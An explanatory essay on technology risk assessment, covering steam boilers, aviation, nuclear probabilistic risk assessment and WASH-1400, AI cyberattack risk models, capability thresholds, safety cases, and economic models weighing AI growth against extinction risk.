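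A deliberate attacker can do great harm with much less ammonium nitrate than exploded in Beirut. In 1995 a lorry bomb containing about two tonnes of it killed 168 people in Oklahoma City. That was three-quarters as many as the Beirut explosion killed, because the bomber chose where to put the bomb.

Accidental explosions have killed at most a few thousand people in a century, and deaths per tonne of fertiliser have fallen enormously, mainly because output has grown. But this measure leaves out pollution, which has grown with output. Fertiliser that washes off fields feeds algae, which use up the oxygen in coastal waters, and some of the nitrogen escapes as nitrous oxide, a greenhouse gas.

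### Aviation

Air travel has the best record of the three. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology estimated a passenger's chance of dying in an accident or attack on a commercial flight. MIT News reports their results in *Study: Flying keeps getting safer*.

| Period | Death risk per boarding | Improvement on the period before |
|---|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 1 in 350,000 | |
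| 1978–1987 | 1 in 750,000 | 2.1 times |
| 1988–1997 | 1 in 1.3 million | 1.7 times |
| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million | 2.1 times |
| 2008–2017 | 1 in 7.9 million | 2.9 times |
| 2018–2022 | 1 in 13.7 million | 1.7 times |

Airlines carried roughly 400 million passengers a year in the first of these periods and about 3 billion a year from 2008 to 2017, which implies that total deaths also fell, from about 1,100 a year to fewer than 400. Safety improved faster than traffic grew, which did not happen with steamboats before 1852 or in the nuclear industry.

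The deadliest aviation accident remains the collision of two Boeing 747s at Tenerife in 1977, which killed 583 people, even though airlines have since flown larger aircraft. The worst case of deliberate misuse did grow, when hijackers killed nearly 3,000 people on 11 September 2001. Most of the victims were on the ground, so the attacks had little effect on death rates based on passengers.

IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counted eight fatal accidents and 394 deaths on board among 38.7 million flights in 2025, compared with an average of six accidents and 198 deaths a year from 2021 to 2025. Two crashes accounted for 77 per cent of the deaths in 2025. With so few accidents, one bad year is weak evidence of a trend. The five-year average rate still fell, from one fatal accident per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 to one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025. IATA's "fatality risk", which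 was 0.17 per million flights in 2025, is not comparable with Barnett's series because it gives a small propeller aircraft the same weight as a full jumbo jet.

Barnett credits better technology, training and the work of safety agencies, though his study did not test these explanations. Accident investigation is one way these factors could make flying safer. The Chicago Convention, an international treaty, obliges states to investigate accidents to prevent future ones rather than to assign blame. Flight recorders preserve evidence even when nobody survives. Regulators can then order every airline to correct a fault that investigators found in one aircraft.

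Reporting near misses lets airlines learn without waiting for a crash. In December 1974 a TWA jet flew into a mountain near Washington, killing 92 people, after its crew misunderstood when they could descend. A United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake six weeks earlier and had warned their company, but the warning never reached TWA. In 1976 the American government opened a confidential reporting system run by the space agency NASA, which has no power to punish pilots.

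Certification is meant to catch faults before passengers fly. For a large airliner, manufacturers have to show that a failure that would destroy the aircraft is "extremely improbable", usually taken to mean a chance of less than one in a billion per flight hour. No fleet flies enough hours to check this figure directly, so regulators rely on analysis and on the manufacturer's honesty about its design.

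That reliance failed with the Boeing 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017. Boeing had given an old design larger engines, which changed how the aircraft handled, and added software called MCAS that could push the nose down to compensate. The software acted on readings from a single sensor. False readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and the two crashes killed 346 people. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had left much of the approval work to Boeing employees, and key FAA officials did not know that Boeing had made the software more powerful late in development.

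Leveson had warned engineers about this kind of design decades earlier. She cited the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses after its makers replaced its hardware safety locks with software. Both designs broke an old engineering rule that no single failure should be able to cause an accident.

The first MAX crash also alerted regulators to the danger, but they did not act in time to prevent the second. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that the flaw could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody corrected it. The agency told pilots how to respond but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. It grounded them only after the second crash, when most other countries had already done so.

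### When experience makes a technology safer

Steam and aviation had plenty of failures to learn from. If boilers explode 200 times a year and a new rule halves the rate, the improvement is obvious within a year. If a reactor accident happens once in 20 years, halving the rate is almost impossible to see. Two centuries would bring about ten accidents at the old rate and five at the new one, but even at the old rate there would be about a one in fifteen chance of five or fewer. Airlines now have so few crashes that they face the same difficulty, which is why they depend on reports of near misses.

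People also have to be able to find the cause of an accident. Many engineers once believed that water inside a boiler broke down into hydrogen and oxygen, and that the hydrogen exploded. Researchers at the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia disproved this in the 1830s with experiments that included blowing up boilers in a quarry. But the institute printed only 500 copies of its report, and many engineers remained confused until a government study repeated the findings to a wider audience in 1849.

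The evidence that independent inspection improves safety is fairly good, because it includes comparisons within a single technology. The 1838 and 1852 steamboat laws applied to the same rivers, but only the 1852 law had a clear effect. It had better-defined tests and inspectors whom owners did not pay. In aviation, IATA reports that airlines on its safety audit register had 0.98 accidents per million flights in 2025, compared with 2.55 for other airlines. This comparison is weaker because richer airlines, in countries with better airports, are more likely to be on the register. IATA also found that African states had completed only 19 per cent of the investigation reports they owed for 2019 to 2023, the lowest share of any region. Africa also had the highest accident rate, though poor investigation is probably not the only reason.

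Finally, the failures stayed local, so when a boiler burst or an aircraft crashed, other operators could change their equipment before the next accident. A shared design weakens this protection. Every 737 MAX had the same software, though airlines could ground that model and fly others. If a failure can spread to other systems, or do lasting harm over a whole region, society gets fewer chances to correct it.

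These conditions make improvement possible, but it can still be slow. American boilers burst often, visibly and one at a time for most of a century before the states adopted common rules. Ammonium nitrate only partly meets these conditions, because its largest explosions are rare and many of the people who store it do not understand it.

### The technologies missing from the record

Successful technologies like steam and aviation also make falling risk look more common than it is, because people still study and admire the technologies that became safe enough to keep. Airlines gave up on hydrogen airships after the *Hindenburg* burned in 1937, so airships have no long downward curve to compare with Barnett's. Nobody can say whether they would have become as safe as aeroplanes.

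The same problem is much more serious for disasters that would leave nobody to keep records. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom call this gap in the evidence an "anthropic shadow" in a 2010 paper. If 1,000 civilisations each adopted a technology with a 10 per cent chance of destroying them, about 900 would survive, and historians in all 900 could truthfully write that no technology had ever destroyed their civilisation. They would write the same if the technology had been harmless, so they can't infer from their own survival whether it was dangerous.

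The hidden risk may be small, and it matters little for boilers. A boiler's size and pressure limit the energy it holds, so no boiler explosion could destroy a country, whatever the historical record contains. Where no such limit is known, people have to look for other evidence, such as near misses and models of how a system could fail.

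## Can the risk of a technology be calculated before it fails?

Even when a disaster has never happened, there are often records of the smaller failures that could combine to cause it. Reactor cores seldom melt, for example, but power cuts are common, and backup generators fail to start often enough for engineers to count the failures. Probabilistic risk assessment uses such counts to estimate how likely the whole accident is. American regulators first applied it in full to reactors in the 1970s, and some researchers now want to apply it to AI.

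### How the calculation works

An analyst begins with something going wrong and asks whether each safeguard then works. The possible answers form an event tree. Suppose a reactor loses grid power once every 20 years (all numbers here are invented). It has two backup generators, and each fails to start one time in 100, so both fail one time in 10,000. Four times out of five, engineers then restore power before the core overheats. Otherwise the core melts, and one meltdown in ten breaks the containment.

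| After the power cut | Calculation | Times per million years |
|---|---|---|
| At least one generator starts | 0.05 × 0.9999 | 49,995 |
| Both generators fail, power returns in time | 0.05 × 0.0001 × 0.8 | 4 |
| Core melts, containment holds | 0.05 × 0.0001 × 0.2 × 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Core melts, containment fails | 0.05 × 0.0001 × 0.2 × 0.1 | 0.1 |

The core melts once in a million years, and a large release follows once in ten million years. A full assessment adds up the results of many such event trees, then estimates where the wind would carry each release and how many people it would harm.

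The figure for the generators comes from a fault tree, which traces a failure back to its causes. Analysts join the causes with "and" if all of them must occur and with "or" if any one is enough. The plant loses backup power only if both generators fail, so the analyst multiplies 1/100 by 1/100.

This calculation is correct only if the generators fail independently. Suppose that in one power cut out of 1,000, a flood or a bad batch of fuel stops both at once. The chance of losing both rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 11 in 10,000, and the reactor melts down about 11 times in a million years instead of once. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and it happened at Fukushima Daiichi when the tsunami flooded most of the backup generators.

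### Consequences without probabilities

In the late 1940s the AEC had no such method, so its safety advisers relied on distance. Led by the physicist Edward Teller, they proposed keeping people at a distance from a reactor, in miles, of 0.01 times the square root of its power in kilowatts. This meant five miles for a 250-megawatt reactor at Hanford, the weapons site in Washington state (Bartel, 2016, *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*). Under the same rule, a modern reactor producing 3,000 megawatts of heat would need 17 miles.

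The rule soon proved unworkable even at remote Hanford, where the circles extended past the edge of the site. In 1953 the head of statistics for General Electric, which ran Hanford, proposed estimating the probability of each small malfunction in a chain and combining the results. The company gave up on realistic estimates after eight months because its staff could not think of all the ways a reactor might fail. Bartel adds that its statisticians knew too little about reactors and its engineers too little about statistics.

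The AEC's first major study of a civilian reactor accident, WASH-740, described consequences without calculating probabilities. Published in 1957, it put the worst case at about 3,400 deaths and $7 billion in property damage. According to the NRC history, the study used pessimistic values throughout to find an upper limit. When asked how likely such an accident was, some experts refused to give any number, because doing so would suggest that somebody could know.

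In 1964 members of Congress asked for an update, expecting newer safety systems to give a better result. But reactors had grown, and the estimated consequences were worse. To put them in context, the AEC hired a contractor, who estimated the chance of a catastrophe at between one in 100 million and one in 10 million billion a year. The range was too wide for the AEC to use. The AEC blamed much of the uncertainty on common-cause failures and decided not to publish the update.

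In 1967 F. R. Farmer of the United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority proposed using the frequency-consequence curve to regulate reactors. He drew a graph with the amount of radioactive iodine released on one axis and the frequency of the release on the other, and put a line across it. A reactor would be acceptable if its possible accidents fell below the line. The line was steep enough that a release ten times as large had to be more than ten times as rare. Engineers could apply this rule only if they could calculate the frequencies.

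### The Rasmussen report

In 1970 Senator Mike Gravel of Alaska asked to see the unpublished update. The AEC refused but promised a new study, and in 1972 it recruited Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to lead the study. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, Stephen Hanauer, the AEC adviser who recruited him, asked, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?"

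More than 50 people worked on the study for three years, using two American plants as examples. The final report, WASH-1400, appeared in October 1975 and put the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. That was higher than many engineers had expected, but the report also found that most meltdowns would do much less harm than people feared. Dixy Lee Ray, the AEC's chair, had already told Congress that a major accident was about as likely as drawing four of a kind in poker twice. Critics objected that poker odds are exact, while the study's estimates were very uncertain.

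After complaints in Congress, the NRC asked the physicist Harold Lewis to lead a review. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) supported event trees and fault trees but not the way Rasmussen's team had used them. They could not tell whether the team's core-melt estimate was too high or too low, but were sure that its margins of error were "greatly understated". Rasmussen's team had too little data, had used some faulty statistics and had no good way to handle failures with a common cause. The reviewers also doubted the team's conclusion that fires and earthquakes added almost nothing to the risk.

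Other errors led the study to overestimate risk. During a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975, operators lost much of their safety equipment but improvised a way to keep the core cool. The study did not account for such improvisation. It was also impossible to prove that a tree included every route to an accident. Lewis and colleagues thought analysts could at best show, with reasonable assurance, that the routes they had left out added little to the risk.

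There was too little operating experience to settle the matter either. The largest American reactors had run for about 300 reactor-years without a core melt. If the true rate had been one melt per 100 reactor-years, there would still have been about a 5 per cent chance of such a record. WASH-1400's estimate was 200 times lower than that rate, and only the calculation supported the difference. Frank von Hippel, one of the seven reviewers, doubted that the method could ever show with high confidence that the rate was well below the upper limit implied by experience.

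Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* was more favourable to Rasmussen. It drew on reviews by the electricity industry's research institute and argued that WASH-1400's average was most likely 12 times too high. But it also found the margins of error too narrow by a factor of 13, so critics and defenders agreed that WASH-1400 had claimed too much precision.

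In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary of WASH-1400. Two months later half the core melted at Three Mile Island, after a small leak and a series of human errors. WASH-1400 had found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk than people had thought, and Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's research did not reflect this. WASH-1400 had also traced much of the meltdown risk in one type of reactor to a valve problem, which the industry then corrected.

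The trees were therefore useful for finding weak points even when nobody could trust the total. In 1975, a study group of the American Physical Society, also led by Lewis, had similarly thought that trees could help engineers compare sequences of failures, but it had no confidence in the absolute probabilities, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear reactor safety*. Regulators came to use the method in this way. Wellock (2011) writes in *The Reactor Safety Study* that risk assessment could be used mainly to make reactors safer once nobody needed it to prove that they were the safest of all technologies.

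### Predicted and observed meltdowns

The world's reactors have since run long enough for a rough check of such predictions. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, in *Open Comprehensive Nuclear Events Database*, count five events in about 15,000 reactor-years up to mid-2018: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and the three reactors that melted at Fukushima. Hofert and Wüthrich (2013), in *Statistical Review of Nuclear Power Accidents*, collected several of the predictions below. The last column shows how many meltdowns each prediction implies over the same period.

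| Source of the rate | Chance per reactor-year | Meltdowns in 15,000 reactor-years |
|---|---|---|
| WASH-1400 (1975) | 1 in 20,000 | 0.75 |
| Biblis plant, Germany (severe accident) | 1 in 33,000 | 0.45 |
| Boiling-water designs, highest estimate | 1 in 100,000 | 0.15 |
| Boiling-water designs, lowest estimate | 1 in 33 million | 0.0005 |
| Observed | 1 in 3,000 | 5 |

If WASH-1400's rate had applied to every reactor, the chance of five or more meltdowns would have been about one in 1,000. But this calculation treats Fukushima's three meltdowns as independent, when one tsunami caused them all. Counting Fukushima as one accident reduces the total to three, and the chance of at least that many is about 4 per cent. The predicted rate still looks too low, but the evidence against it is much weaker.

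The comparison also depends on which reactors are counted. WASH-1400 examined two American plants, so Chernobyl, a Soviet design without a Western-style containment, is a poor test of it. American power reactors of the usual types had one meltdown, at Three Mile Island, in roughly 4,500 reactor-years. At WASH-1400's rate, the chance of at least one meltdown in that time was about 20 per cent, so the American record alone does not contradict the study. Including earlier accidents in which part of a core melted, such as the one at the Fermi plant in 1966, would raise the observed rate.

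Many predictions also leave out causes that appear in the accident record. An analyst who considers only pumps, valves and pipes may calculate the risk from those parts correctly and still miss the risk from an earthquake. Human error is also hard to include, because operators made the accident at Three Mile Island worse but prevented one at Browns Ferry.

Defenders of the lower predictions argue that the old accidents are a poor guide to the risk of today's reactors, because operators have since improved their equipment and training. That is reasonable for newer designs and for faults that engineers have corrected. But Hofert and Wüthrich found no decline after 1988 in the rate of accidents costing more than $20 million. Most of these accidents were not meltdowns. The list of accidents came from Benjamin Sovacool, who also co-wrote the study of 216 nuclear accidents and incidents. That study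 found a similarly flat rate since the late 1980s, but the two results are not independent.

The lowest prediction cannot be tested, because if 400 reactors all met it, they would have an average of one meltdown in about 80,000 years. It could be right for the failures included in the calculation, but the observed rate of meltdowns makes it unwise to rely on such a figure for a whole fleet.

### Modelling AI-assisted cyberattacks

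Regulators have begun to ask AI developers for similar calculations. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "state of the art" risk modelling but does not define the term. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop with 22 experts to set out what such risk models would need. Like Chin, the paper treats an AI model's capabilities as sources of risk, not as risks in themselves, because the harm also depends on who uses the model and how well the target is defended.

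The most detailed attempts concern cyberattacks. In 2025 Malcolm Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a research organisation, published a general method, and a team led by Steve Barrett applied it. An analyst first picks a kind of attacker, a target and a way in. The analyst then divides the attack into steps, using a public catalogue of hackers' techniques called MITRE ATT&CK. The analyst also uses past attacks to estimate how much damage such attacks would do each year without AI.

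Next, experts look at an AI model's scores on two tests of hacking ability, Cybench and BountyBench. They estimate how much a model with those scores would change the number of attackers, how often each one attacks, the chance of success at each step and the damage from a successful attack. A computer repeatedly draws values from the experts' ranges and combines them to give a range for the yearly damage.

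An invented example shows how small changes multiply. Fifty attackers each try four times a year, and each attack has five steps with a 50 per cent chance of success at each step. On average, 6.25 of the 200 attempts succeed, causing $12.5 million in damage at $2 million each. With AI, 75 attackers each try six times, and the chance of success per step rises to 60 per cent. About 35 attempts then succeed and cause $70 million in damage, more than five times as much, though no single estimate rose by more than half. If the experts had instead chosen 55 per cent per step, the damage would be $45 million, and at 70 per cent it would be $151 million.

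Barrett's team found that AI increased the estimated risk across the kinds of attack they modelled, Jackson and colleagues report. In some scenarios AI gave attackers new abilities, while in others it let them attack more often or let less skilled people take part. These findings are based on organised expert judgement rather than measurements of damage.

Some of the "experts" were language models, which the researchers used because few people understand both hacking and AI well. Jackson and colleagues call the evidence for this practice promising but point out that it is circular to judge the danger of AI with the help of similar AI. Several of them work at SaferAI, so their paper is not an outside review of SaferAI's models, although they are open about the weaknesses.

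One of these weaknesses is again the problem of common causes. Most current models assume that the steps of an attack succeed independently, but an AI system that is good at one step is probably good at the others. Suppose the chance of success per step still averages 50 per cent, but half the attackers have a strong AI model that succeeds at each step 90 per cent of the time, and the rest have a weak one that succeeds 10 per cent of the time. A five-step attack then succeeds 30 per cent of the time, not the 3 per cent that multiplying the averages would give. Modellers could include this dependence between steps, but they have little data on it.

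Other difficulties have no close equivalent in a reactor. Attackers look for another way in when defenders improve, whereas a valve doesn't change its behaviour when someone strengthens a pipe. People can also use a general-purpose AI system for tasks its developers never considered, so its uses can't be listed the way a reactor's parts can. A risk model that covers only a few scenarios will probably underestimate the total risk. It may still show which defence would help most, but it can't show that an AI system is safe enough.

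Nobody can yet check the totals against experience, because the catastrophes they describe have not happened. Researchers can test some of the estimates behind them. In an uplift study, for example, they set novices the same hacking task, give only some of them access to an AI model, and compare the results with the modellers' estimates. Records of ordinary cyberattacks are less useful because they seldom show whether AI was involved. As more attackers use AI, researchers will also find it harder to learn how much damage those attackers would have done without it.

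### Capability thresholds

Because risk is hard to estimate, AI developers mostly use capability as a substitute. They decide in advance which abilities would be dangerous, test each new model for them and add safeguards if it has them. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, sorted models into safety levels and required stronger security and limits on use at each higher level, though Anthropic has revised it several times since. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has used two levels since 2025. A model is "High" if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and "Critical" if it could open new ones. OpenAI requires safeguards for a High model before release, and for a Critical model during development as well.

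Developers can test a model for an ability before releasing it, but they cannot yet count the attacks it may enable. But a capability threshold does not specify how much risk is acceptable. The same model is more dangerous if millions of anonymous people can use it than if a hundred vetted researchers can, and less dangerous once defenders have repaired the flaws it could exploit. Many thresholds are also vague. Jackson and colleagues cite "meaningful uplift" towards a biological weapon, which identifies the right concern but is too imprecise to enforce consistently.

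Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung argued in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024) that developers should first decide how much risk is acceptable. A company might require, for instance, that its model not raise the chance of a certain amount of economic damage by more than a set number of percentage points. They considered such a risk threshold more principled than a capability threshold but harder to evaluate reliably, so they advised companies to use it to help set capability thresholds and to rely mainly on those when making decisions.

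The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has set risk thresholds for reactors since 1986. One of its goals is that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1 per cent to a nearby resident's risk of dying promptly in an accident of any kind. Regulators would struggle to apply such a goal to AI until estimates of its risk improve. Two teams could reach opposite conclusions about the same model just because their experts chose slightly different chances of success at each step.

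Capability is also becoming harder to measure. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures it by a model's time horizon, meaning the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. When a model is near the top of a test, few harder tasks remain to distinguish it from a better model. If a test had only ten very long tasks and a model completed seven, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 35 to 93 per cent. A developer with a threshold in that range could not be sure whether the model had crossed it.

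### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each claim. Operators of British nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have to produce them. In a safety case for a model, an AI developer might argue that the model cannot carry out a serious cyberattack, and support this with test results. If the model can, the developer would have to show that its safeguards would stop anyone from using it for one.

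Jackson and colleagues see safety cases and risk models as complementary. A risk model can supply probabilities as evidence for a safety case, which is an argument for why the evidence justifies a decision. But a safety case does not have to cover every danger or include the probability of each one, and a well-organised argument can still rest on a poor estimate.

In September 2026 OpenAI called for safety cases before frontier models are trained. A developer could not test the model, because it would not exist yet. The developer would have to predict the model's abilities from smaller models, or show that the safeguards would hold even if the model proved more capable than expected. The AEC faced a similar problem in the 1960s, when it approved reactors several times larger than any that American utilities had operated.

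## When do larger benefits justify larger risks?

Even if a government knew the exact probability of disaster, it would still have to decide whether a technology was worth having. Weinberg left that choice to society in the case of nuclear power. Engineers and economists have since sought a rule for how much risk a given benefit can justify.

### Starr's cube law

In 1969 Chauncey Starr, dean of engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles, proposed using Americans' past behavior to determine how much risk a technology's benefits justify. He assumed that accident records reveal a lasting balance between risk and benefit, which governments could apply to new technologies. He concluded that the risk people accept rises roughly with the cube of the benefit, so a technology twice as beneficial could be about eight times as dangerous. He also concluded that people accept voluntary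 risks about 1,000 times as great as the risks others impose on them.

*Revealed Preferences* (Otway and Cohen, 1975) retraced how Starr reached these results. Starr noticed that accident rates in American mines rose with roughly the cube of miners' wages. He then estimated the risk of death and the yearly benefit in dollars for a range of activities, and plotted risk against benefit. The voluntary activities seemed to lie along one cubic curve and the involuntary ones along another, where the risk was about 1,000 times lower for the same benefit.

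Otway and Cohen reanalysed the data and did not find the cube law. Only part of a miner's wage is payment for danger, because workers in safe jobs earn wages too. Once they subtracted $2 an hour for ordinary labour, risk rose roughly in proportion to the remaining pay. For example, if one mine pays $2.50 an hour and another pays $3, the wage is 20 per cent higher, and the cube law predicts 73 per cent more risk. But the payment for danger doubles, from 50 cents to $1, so a 73 per cent increase in risk is a little less than proportional.

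The other curves did no better. Otway and Cohen found that the voluntary activities fitted a power of 1.8. The involuntary curve had only four points, and Starr had placed one of them, natural hazards, arbitrarily because it had no benefit to measure. The remaining three fitted a sixth power. The two refitted curves crossed, so the gap between voluntary and involuntary risk was not a constant factor of 1,000. Otway and Cohen did not trust their own curves either, because moving a single point would change them greatly.

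Starr's estimates of benefit were just as sensitive to the method used. He valued electricity at about $1,000 a year per person by estimating how much national income would fall without it. Otway and Cohen instead used the electricity industry's contribution to national output and got at most $100. If acceptable risk rises with the cube of the benefit, that difference changes the acceptable risk by a factor of 1,000.

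Accident records also can't show whether people are content with the risks they run. For *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, and their spouses to rate the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies, and to judge how safe each should be. The respondents thought most of the risks were too high, and the risks they perceived had little relation to the benefits. But the levels of risk they considered acceptable rose with benefit.

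They also tolerated more risk from voluntary activities, but this was only one of nine characteristics the researchers examined. The nine could be reduced to roughly two: how new and poorly understood a risk is, and how much people dread its consequences. Nuclear power rated high on both. The sample was small and not very typical of the country, but the results support a weaker version of Starr's claim. People will accept more risk for more benefit, but not according to a fixed formula, and the kind of risk matters as well as its size.

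### Growth against extinction

Economists usually approach the question from the other direction, by asking what a society should accept if it wants the greatest expected welfare. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford University, did this for AI. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, supposes that AI makes consumption grow at a rate g but brings a constant chance δ of human extinction in each year of use. After T years, expected welfare is proportional to

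e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT))

The first part is the chance that humanity has survived. The second is the wellbeing, u, that people get from their new level of consumption, which started at c₀. Running the AI for another year is worthwhile as long as

δ × v < g

where v is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Jones puts a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and consumption per person at about $40,000, so v is roughly 6.

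Suppose that AI raises growth to 10 per cent a year and carries a 1 per cent annual risk of extinction. If a year of life is worth 6 times a year's consumption (v = 6), the expected loss from another year of AI is 6 per cent of consumption, which is less than the 10 per cent gain. As people get richer, v rises, and they should stop using AI when v reaches 10. If the risk is 2 per cent a year, the expected loss is already 12 per cent, and they should never start. The decision therefore depends on the risk figure, and Jones calls both figures "completely made up".

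When v reaches 10 depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Economists describe this with a number, γ. At γ = 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. At γ = 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and at γ = 3 a quarter as much. With a risk of 1 per cent a year, Jones gets these results:

| γ | Years of AI-driven growth | Consumption multiplied by | Total chance of extinction |
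|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

A society whose risk aversion (γ) is 1 should accept a one in three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer, but if γ is 2, it should stop taking that risk after less than five years. When γ is above 1, wellbeing has a ceiling however much people consume, so even unlimited wealth justifies only a small risk of extinction.

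In Jones's second model, adopting AI carries a one-time risk of extinction, but AI can also lengthen lives. The table shows the largest chance of extinction worth accepting. In the columns for longer lives, AI cuts the yearly death rate from 1 to 0.5 per cent, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
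|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

At γ = 2, longer lives matter far more than infinite consumption, because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does. People in the model discount the future by 1 per cent a year for impatience and another 1 per cent for the chance of dying, which makes the future worth 1/0.02, or 50 years of wellbeing. Halving the death rate raises this to 1/0.015, or about 67 years. That gain alone would justify a 25 per cent chance of losing everything.

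This result depends on treating extinction as the sum of individual deaths. In the model, a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies is as bad as the certain death of 10 per cent of the population. Jones notes that many people would disagree, and anyone who thinks extinction is worse should accept less risk than the table shows. The model also has one planner choosing for everyone. Jones points out that poor people have more to gain from extra consumption than rich people, and so more reason to take the risk. But nobody could opt out of it, and Fischhoff's participants were less willing to accept risks imposed on them.

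### The case for going faster

In Jones's first model, a society that rejects AI faces no risk of extinction, but in reality some dangerous technologies already exist. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Aschenbrenner and Trammell, 2024) argues that when existing technology is dangerous, faster growth can raise the risk in the short run but lower the chance that a catastrophe ever happens.

Part of the argument for accepting larger risks is that faster growth can shorten a dangerous period. Suppose a civilisation's technology has a 1 per cent chance of destroying it each year until later technology removes the danger. If this stage lasts 100 years, the civilisation has a 37 per cent chance of surviving it. If growth twice as fast cuts the stage to 50 years, the chance rises to 61 per cent. Even if the faster growth raised the yearly risk to 1.5 per cent, the chance would be 47 per cent. A civilisation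 that stopped growing partway through would face the danger for ever.

The argument also holds that as people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and their future is worth more, so they will give up more consumption for safety. Risk may therefore rise at first and then fall, as pollution has in some countries, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. The falling value of consumption, which made Jones's society cautious about AI, also makes this society willing to pay for protection. In a later version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is usually above zero and may be high.

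The result depends mainly on the danger continuing when growth stops. A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum post about an early version of the paper, expected that if growth halted for 1,000 years, the risk would fall almost to zero because nobody would be inventing new dangerous technologies. If most of the danger comes from new inventions, faster growth brings the same dangers sooner without reducing them, and it increases them if trying many things at once is disproportionately dangerous. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept both points in a passage quoted in *Strategy* (2026), a blog essay on the paper.

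The argument that wealth buys safety has critics. The philosopher David Thorstad objected that the 2020 version blamed risk on consumption when technology is the more likely cause, according to *Summary*, a forum post on his work. A commenter on the post argued that fear of being conquered can lead a country to build dangerous technology however rich it is. The December 2024 version limits its claim to growth that speeds up all sectors equally. It is therefore a poor argument for speeding up AI alone, because the technologies that protect against AI might not keep pace.

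### The case for waiting

Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman give nearly the opposite advice in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023). They model a society that doesn't know how harmful a new technology is but learns more over time. If the society couldn't fully undo the harm, it should adopt the technology gradually, and speed up as it gains more reason to think the technology is safe.

An invented example shows when waiting is worthwhile. Suppose a technology would bring $10 billion a year for ten years if it is harmless, but there is a 20 per cent chance that it is harmful, in which case adopting it would bring no benefit and do $100 billion of damage. Adopting it now is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100, or $60 billion on average. If a year of research would show whether it is harmful, waiting would lose a year of benefits but avoid the damage, and would be worth 0.8 × 90, or $72 billion.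 But if people could abandon a harmful technology in time to keep the damage to $10 billion, adopting it now would be worth $78 billion, which is more than waiting would be worth.

Larger benefits can strengthen the case for waiting. Acemoglu and Lensman find that if the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster growth is a reason to adopt it more slowly. In the example, doubling both the benefit and the damage doubles the advantage of waiting, from $12 billion to $24 billion.

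The model supports waiting only if the harm is hard to reverse and society can learn about it without widespread use. Boiler explosions were irreversible for the people they killed, but other owners could change their equipment afterward. Researchers learned a good deal by bursting boilers in a quarry, but much of what engineers knew came from boilers in service. If people can learn about a technology only by using it, waiting delays the benefits and teaches them little.

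### State hazard and step hazard

Whether delay is dangerous depends on where the danger comes from. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished the risk of being in a state from the risk of moving to a new one. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) applies this distinction to AI. State hazard is the danger per month of having a model of a given capability in the world, while step hazard is the danger, per unit of capability gained, of training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows.

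Slower development adds state hazard and leaves step hazard unchanged. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI model carries a hazard of 1 per cent a month and that moving to the next model adds 6 per cent. The total is 8 per cent if the move takes two months and 10 per cent if it takes four. The delay is worthwhile only if people learn enough in the extra time to bring the total below 8 per cent.

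Gan's equation for the monthly hazard includes that learning:

hazard = (state hazard + step hazard × pace) × e^(−S)

S, the stock of safety knowledge, grows as researchers work and protects against all later models. A month's delay near the start gives researchers time to add to S before the more dangerous models arrive. The value of the delay is the share of later hazard that a month of learning removes, multiplied by the hazard still to come, minus the current model's hazard during that month.

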